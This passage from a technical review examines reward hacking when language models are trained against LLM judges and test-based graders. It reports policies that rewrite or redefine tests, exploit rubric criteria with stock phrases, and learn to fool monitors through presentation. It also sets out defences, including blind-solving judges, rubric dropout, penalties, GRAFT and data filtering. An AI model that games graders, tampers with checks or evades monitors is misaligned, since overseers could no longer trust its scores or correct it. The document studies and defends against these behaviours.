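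In one run, the judge's approval rate on 256 test questions rose from 0.652 to 0.813, while exact accuracy went from 0.242 to 0.234. Approval also rose in two of the other four runs, again without a significant change in accuracy. The required answer format left the policy little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and gave it many wrong answers to make more convincing. Training Qwen3-4B in the same way had a larger effect, with approval rising from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

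In the Qwen runs, the new errors were short, tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic rather than empty phrases, and judges from other model families accepted many of them too. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used that panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

The fix is to have the judge answer the question itself first and accept the response only if the two answers match. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers after self-training under four procedures. The middle two rows come from a subset of 128 test questions, and the others come from the full set of 1,319.

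| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer shown | 90.6% |
| Same, with instructions to solve the problem and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Write down its own answer first, with the response in view | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the response | 1.0% |

Zhou explains the last row with a simple bound. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

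FPR ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy at solving the problems

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason freely, which puts the limit at about 7%. The 71.9% in the second row is about ten times that, so the response evidently influenced the judge's answer despite the instructions.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that large judges make mistakes because they match their own answer to the reference. Zhou's procedure instead compares the judge's answer with the response. A response containing only "Thought process:" has no answer to match, so it fails.

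Zhou then used blind solving as the reward for the Gemma policy, with Qwen3-4B as the solver. In all three runs, the approval rate stayed within one question of exact accuracy, and the judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. But the policy did not get better at mathematics, and in the first run its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.242 to 0.211. Blind solving made the score trustworthy, but these short runs give no evidence that it also makes training more effective.

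Blind solving, in which the judge writes its own solution first, needs a judge that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 candidate programs and comparing its approval of the chosen program with that program's real pass rate. Blind solving narrowed the gap between the two from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which got most of the problems wrong.

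The final answer must also be something a program can match, which rules out essays and medical advice. The bound gives little protection if the policy and the solver tend to make the same mistakes on problems that are hard for the solver. The method requires one extra full solution per question. Since the solver does not take the response as input, a trainer could generate that solution once and use it as an answer key for every rollout.

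### Scoring a random part of the rubric

For open-ended tasks, the policy can exploit the rubric as well as the judge. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening each response with a tidy bulleted summary. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such habits earn reward less reliably by ignoring a random part of each rubric in *Rubric Dropout*.

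At each training step, their method drops a fixed fraction of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All rollouts for the prompt use the same remaining criteria because GRPO compares the rollouts with one another. The method makes a new selection at the next step. It needs no extra judge calls because the judge already grades the whole rubric in a single call.

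Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts most. Suppose response A beats its group on one criterion worth 4 points, while response B does so on four criteria worth 1 point each. Both lead by 4 under the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 on average, but A's lead is either 0 or 4, while B's is usually between 1 and 3. A's signal is noisier, so it should be slower to learn from. They offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results. Training also still pushes the model towards A as strongly as towards B on average, so the model could still learn the shortcut over a long run.

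They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to separate test prompts that had their own rubrics. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average score Sonnet assigned between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
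|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains are fairly convincing because all six are above 2 points, but the medical gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, which is no better than with the full rubric. Nearly every other figure comes from a single run.

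Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. All three 8-billion-parameter science runs peaked between 67% and 70% near step 200. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with about 30% of it dropped, and 16.4 with about 50% dropped. Stopping any of these runs at its peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge.

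On the medical task with the largest model, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores slightly above the full rubric's, while dropping 60% gave a slightly lower score of 27.7. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most lowered the score further, to 27.0. This weighting may increase the pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

Random dropping works poorly when two criteria reward nearly the same thing, because if only one is dropped, the other still rewards the shortcut. With a 50% dropout rate, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups similarly worded criteria in advance and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model they ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs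 ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

None of this addresses a phrase that makes the judge credit every criterion. If a response can get full marks by claiming to meet the rubric, it will also get full marks on whichever half of the rubric remains.

### Broad repairs and single patches

The simplest repair is to add a rule that rejects the pattern a developer has found. This is quick and works when the fault is narrow, as with the stricter tags and stopping rule that ended Ring-Zero's trailing text. Such fixes have often worked well for programs that grade by fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi cite one project that cut exploits of the graders for tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks, and another that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

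An LLM judge usually has more than one weakness, so a policy can switch to another when one is blocked. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy exploited, the policy adopted a different one within 20 steps of when the first had taken off.

Retraining on a few known strings can make a judge worse. Li and colleagues sorted the strings they had found into nine kinds by surface form and retrained Omni-Judge, a Llama-based grader, on different selections. They then tested it on strings they had discovered with other model families.

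| Strings used in retraining | New strings accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 100% |
| The 10 that had worked on the most problems | 98.2% | 100% |
| 10 spread across all nine kinds | 4.0% | 100% |
| 5, each of a different kind | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 50, mostly of two kinds | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal attention to each kind | 10.0% | 100% |

Variety mattered far more than the number of strings or how well each had worked. Li and colleagues retrained the judge only once per selection, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 4% and 98% for two sets of ten is too large to ignore. The judge retrained with five strings erred in the opposite direction, rejecting about one correct answer in six. The Qwen3 judge from the GRPO experiment improved about equally with and without the balancing, so the training runs don't show whether variety also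 matters for a policy.

Filtering the judge's input has similar limits. Removing strings with special formatting markers and other telltale text cut Omni-Judge's acceptance rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered the Qwen3 judge's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also fooled it. It accepted "Okay," as a complete answer on 85% of MATH problems.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent trained against an LLM judge on search tasks. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong results. The developers added a simple check of the response's general style that did not depend on the task or mention the trick. This check stopped the agent from gaming the judge in follow-up training.

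Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

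## Training against shortcuts when the grader stays imperfect

A hardened judge still accepts some wrong answers, and a policy can exploit it by learning to produce just one kind reliably. Other methods leave the grader's mistakes in place and change what the policy learns from them. Most use a monitor, a second check that flags rollouts that seem to exploit the grader. A monitor can be an LLM judge, a text search or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations).

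Researchers have tested most of these methods on programming tasks in which the policy can tamper with its own tests. The main exception is GRAFT (October 2026), which they also tested on tasks where certain words earn reward.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can correct the rewards without a monitor. The simplest correction uses J, the gap between what right and wrong responses earn on average:

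corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

In the earlier example, with a false-positive rate of 10%, a false-negative rate of 20% and a J of 0.7, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7, or −0.14. The grader accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so correct responses earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0, as they would with an error-free grader.

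GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so trainers apply it after normalizing. Gupta and Joshi also describe a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which the trainer estimates by sending about a tenth of a rule's rejections to a small model. When a rule wrongly rejected certain answer formats, this version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction.

No published work tests either version against false positives that the policy can trigger, and there is little reason to expect either to succeed. The correction gives every accepted response the same value, so an accepted "{" still receives as much reward as a solution.

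### Discarding and penalizing flagged rollouts

A trainer with a monitor can discard a flagged rollout, so it doesn't affect the update, or penalize it by subtracting from its reward. Researchers compared the two methods in 2025 by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for correctly formatted code. The model could also pass by redefining the function that ran the tests, and without a countermeasure it did so in 79% of its responses to test problems.

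With a perfect monitor, penalizing exploits reduced their rate to about 0%, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. Discarding was slightly less effective because it removed only successful exploits. Responses that redefined the function but also solved the problem stayed in training, so the model kept redefining the function more often.

The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all the monitors, four runs with discarding ended with exploit rates above 20%, compared with one run with penalties. Less accurate monitors also lowered coding performance, because they flagged more responses that contained no exploit. At the same monitor accuracy, coding scores were 2.3 points higher with discarding than with penalties. There were only three runs per method, so these differences are tentative.

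A penalty has to be large enough to make the exploit a bad bet. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. An exploit earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it:

average reward for the exploit = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails scores 0.5 before any mistaken penalty. If the policy solves a share s of the problems, honest attempts score 0.5 + 3s − 0.3 on average, where 0.3 is the average loss from mistaken penalties. The exploit therefore scores higher on average whenever s is below 20%. A penalty of 4 points lowers the exploit's average to −0.1, but honest attempts also lose more points each time they are penalized by mistake.

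This arithmetic should also apply to formatting and keyword shortcuts, since it depends only on the rewards and the monitor's error rates. Getting a good monitor is the harder part. A text search can catch every use of a known phrase, but the policy may then switch to another phrase, just as Lyu and colleagues' policies switched to another exploit when a rule blocked their first.

### Policies that get past the monitor

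The 2025 runs also showed signs that policies were exploiting the monitors. In runs where the exploit took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, responses grew much longer as the exploit spread, and the judge was least accurate on long responses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps. Most runs with an ordinary probe or judge penalty still ended in exploitation. The 2025 probe penalty had prevented exploitation completely, but that probe was trained on examples of the same kind of exploit, while the new one was trained on other tasks. The new judge's prompt also described reward hacking only in general terms, whereas the old one described this exploit.

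In runs with a judge penalty, the policies in effect learned a second shortcut, which was to fool the monitor through presentation. They added explanations after the code in 29% of exploits, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor, and exploits with such explanations were slightly more likely to get past the judge. Judges that mistake layout and confident wording for quality would probably be just as vulnerable as monitors.

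Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate by flipping true labels at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

Accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to which judge to use. Four judges scored about the same before training, but the policy trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the problems, while the one trained with the less capable Qwen3-235B solved 12.7%. Adding a second judge may not help much, since what fooled one judge often fooled the others. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the policy had never trained against.

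Stronger penalties suppressed the exploit but increased the training pressure to evade the monitor. With the heaviest penalty, which scaled with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing only wrong answers. Discarding flagged rollouts kept the policy from changing its internal activity to get past a probe, but it did not prevent exploits that the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a judge, discarding had no advantage over penalties.

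Even without a monitor, the exploit took over less often on easier problems, with a rate of 60% of runs on the easiest and 100% on the hardest. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' results for judges.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons together to two tasks outside programming. In one, a medical chatbot earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a model earned reward for adding details to biographies, even invented ones. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems, the rate of wrongful agreement fell by 23.2 points and the measured hallucination rate by 86.2 points. The best set-up with a probe lowered the measured hallucination rate by only 9 points, partly because the probe detected just 30% of the exploits that emerged in training.

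These two tasks are good evidence that monitoring can work on ordinary prose. Neither rewarded a particular layout or word, though agreement with the user is similar to the flattery that some preference models favor.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the exploit, then removes that instruction when training ends. If the instruction already makes the exploit likely, training puts less pressure on the model to become more inclined to exploit in general. The model may therefore behave normally once the instruction is gone.

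In the 2025 comparison, this gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. The prompt that protected best also cost the most coding performance.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation on an arithmetic game. The model must combine numbers such as 44, 19 and 35 to reach a target such as 98. It returns a solution file and a test file, so it can pass by solving the problem or by changing either file. Inoculation nearly eliminated the exploit once the instruction was removed, but accuracy dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

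None of these tests involved formatting or keywords. A developer can easily write an instruction such as "you may open with 'Certainly'", but has to know about the shortcut first. The goblin references in OpenAI's models are also a reason for caution. They spread to other prompts even though the Nerdy instructions had invited playful language, much as an inoculation prompt would.

### Confining the shortcut to removable parameters

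A penalty trains the policy to avoid what the monitor can detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine tuning), a method that uses the monitor without making it part of the reward.

1. The trainer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep (the retain set) and one to delete later (the forget set).
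2. The policy writes its rollouts with both sets switched on, and the usual faulty grader scores them.
3. The monitor flags some rollouts. An unflagged rollout updates both sets, while a flagged one updates only the forget set, at double strength.
4. The policy also practices on a separate task without the loophole, with only the retain set switched on, so that this set learns to work alone.
5. After training, the trainer deletes the forget set.

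GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the monitor flags four of eight rollouts, all with a reward of 1, and the other four are one correct answer and three wrong ones. The ordinary group mean is 0.625, which would give the unflagged rollouts advantages of 0.72, −1.21, −1.21 and −1.21. Because these sum to a negative number, training would lower the probability of the unflagged rollouts overall. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean of the unflagged rollouts, 0.25, which gives them advantages of 1.45, −0.48, −0.48 and −0.48. These sum to zero apart from rounding.

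Four of the six small tasks that Ward and colleagues used directly test keyword shortcuts. In one, the model answers questions about household objects and earns a bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor can't detect "indeed".

| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Does the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes |
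| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes |

With penalties for flagged answers, the policy consistently wrote "indeed". Discarding flagged rollouts also left high rates of undetected shortcuts across the six tasks. GRAFT left fewer shortcuts than any other method, including ones that the monitor couldn't detect. Its policies still improved at the tasks, but often less than policies trained with penalties.

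GRAFT's success depends on which words the monitor catches. In an addition task with the same four words, GRAFT worked when the monitor caught only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues reversed the monitor so that it missed only "indeed", the policy used a rewarded word about 60% of the time, even after they deleted the forget set. Before training, "indeed" was much more common than the other three words in that task, so the reversed monitor probably missed most of the rewarded responses.

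They also trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, with a monitor that caught only tests rewritten to pass automatically. Penalties eliminated that exploit, but the policy learned to remove the rule that each number be used once, and did so in about 26% of responses. A developer relying only on the monitor would have thought this policy was honest. The GRAFT policy exploited the tests in 1.6% of responses after deletion, compared with 4.7% before training, and its solve rate on a version without the loophole rose by about 16 points. Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT here but matched it when only half of the prompts had the loophole.

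Deleting the forget set also removes shortcuts that the monitor never flagged, but the reason is unclear. Ward and colleagues suggest that when a policy already earns rewards from a flagged exploit, training puts little pressure on it to find another. This fits the Countdown-Code runs, where undetected exploits didn't become more common, but it can't explain the small tasks in which undetected exploits appeared throughout training. In those tasks, the forget set may already make such exploits so likely that they cause little further change, or it may absorb most of the change. The evidence for both ideas is limited.

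The keyword tasks used a model with only 135 million parameters, and all the monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple programs with deliberate blind spots. Ward and colleagues also picked tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be worth using. In the small tasks, they had no suitable separate task for step 4, so they penalized flagged responses in that step instead. When they left the step out, performance fell to nearly zero on two of the six tasks.

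GRAFT should work on other keyword shortcuts when the monitor catches a good share of them. Layout shortcuts may be harder because many correct answers also have headings. A monitor that flags headings would send much of what those answers teach into the forget set, and the model would lose it when the trainer deletes that set.

### Discounting by an internal direction

The monitor can also read the policy's own activations. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, looked for a direction in those activations that distinguishes taking a shortcut from solving the task.

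 They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in this respect, none of them about code, and used 60 to find the direction. It is the average difference in activity between the two sentences in a pair:

d = average of (activity for the shortcut sentence − activity for the honest sentence)

A rollout's shortcut score is the dot product of its activity with d, which measures how far the activity points that way. The trainer converts this to z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average score. When z is positive, the reward becomes

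new reward = reward × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

The sigmoid rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength of the discount. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their full reward. GRPO then calculates advantages from the new rewards.

Wu and Tang used nearly the same programming set-up as the 2025 comparison, with 3.5 points for a successful exploit and 0.5 for code that runs but fails the tests. If z is 1, the sigmoid is 0.73. With α at 1, the exploit earns 3.5 × 0.27, or 0.94, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With α at 2, the discount becomes a penalty, and the exploit earns 3.5 × (1 − 1.46), or −1.62. This probably explains why the exploit rate for one model, Phi-4-mini, was 84.0% with α at 1 and 24.9% with α at 2.

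The table shows results in percent, with α set to 2. The third method blocks the direction while the policy generates its rollouts but does not change the rewards.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, exploit rate | Phi-4-mini, problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B, exploit rate | Llama-3.2-3B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Discounted reward | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
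| Blocked direction | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Training without the loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Wu and Tang chose α from tests on Phi-4-mini, so the Llama result is the fairer test. It is unclear how their method separates exploits from honest attempts, because they describe reading the activity at the last token of the prompt, where it is the same for every rollout in a group. Anyone reproducing the method would presumably have to score the response itself.

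Their runs also show that a shortcut can return after an early decline. The policies first tried to rewrite the tests but usually failed their own versions, so they went back to solving problems. After about 25 steps, they started rewriting the tests again and succeeded. This happened sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update.

They tested the direction only on rewritten tests, although one of their sentence pairs describes scoring well by including the keywords an evaluator checks for. The direction might therefore detect a policy that represents its behavior as gaming a keyword check, but it may miss one that writes "Solution" out of habit.

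*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes using an internal direction, instead of a monitor, to decide which updates go into removable parameters. This reduced exploits to zero in an easy environment but did not work in realistic ones. In the easy environment, a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves also reduced exploits to zero, so a good result in one simple task is weak evidence that a direction represents shortcuts.

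*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a KL penalty that needs neither a monitor nor a direction. The penalty applies only to the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, leaving its responses free to change, and is meant to keep training from changing how the model represents the task. Exploit rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. It is uncertain whether the penalty would stop a model from learning to add a stock phrase, since the model could do so without changing how it represents the task.

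### Cleaning the fine-tuning data

Models can learn some shortcuts before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to Countdown-Code problems from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests o4-mini returned with them. O4-mini had sometimes changed the tests when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

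Before reinforcement learning, the models fine-tuned on this data almost never used the exploit. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used it in more than 96% of responses in the final evaluation. Without this fine-tuning, the same model had not learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The examples also seem to have taught it a particular method, because it nearly always rewrote the test file, as o4-mini had. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat without any examples changed the target number instead.

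Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the proportion of cheating examples by training three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating. Higher proportions generally made the exploit appear sooner. For Qwen2.5-3B, the exploit rate leveled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheating, and at 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were.

They then checked the solutions against the true rules of the game, removed every cheating example, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any method they tried. Penalties during reinforcement learning also kept the exploit rate below 20% while accuracy continued to improve. Instructions not to change the tests suppressed the exploit, but true accuracy fell to about 40% with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one.

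Filtering requires a trusted check only once, on a fixed dataset, while penalties require a detector throughout training. But filtering can't stop a policy from learning a shortcut on its own, as two of the eight models did without fine-tuning on examples of it.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this only on code, but the mechanism should also apply to phrases and layouts. Lyu and colleagues planted empty responses in the same way, and OpenAI found creature words in the data for its next model. But the filter would have to be different, because a correct answer that mentions a goblin passes any correctness check. A developer has to search for the word itself, as OpenAI did.
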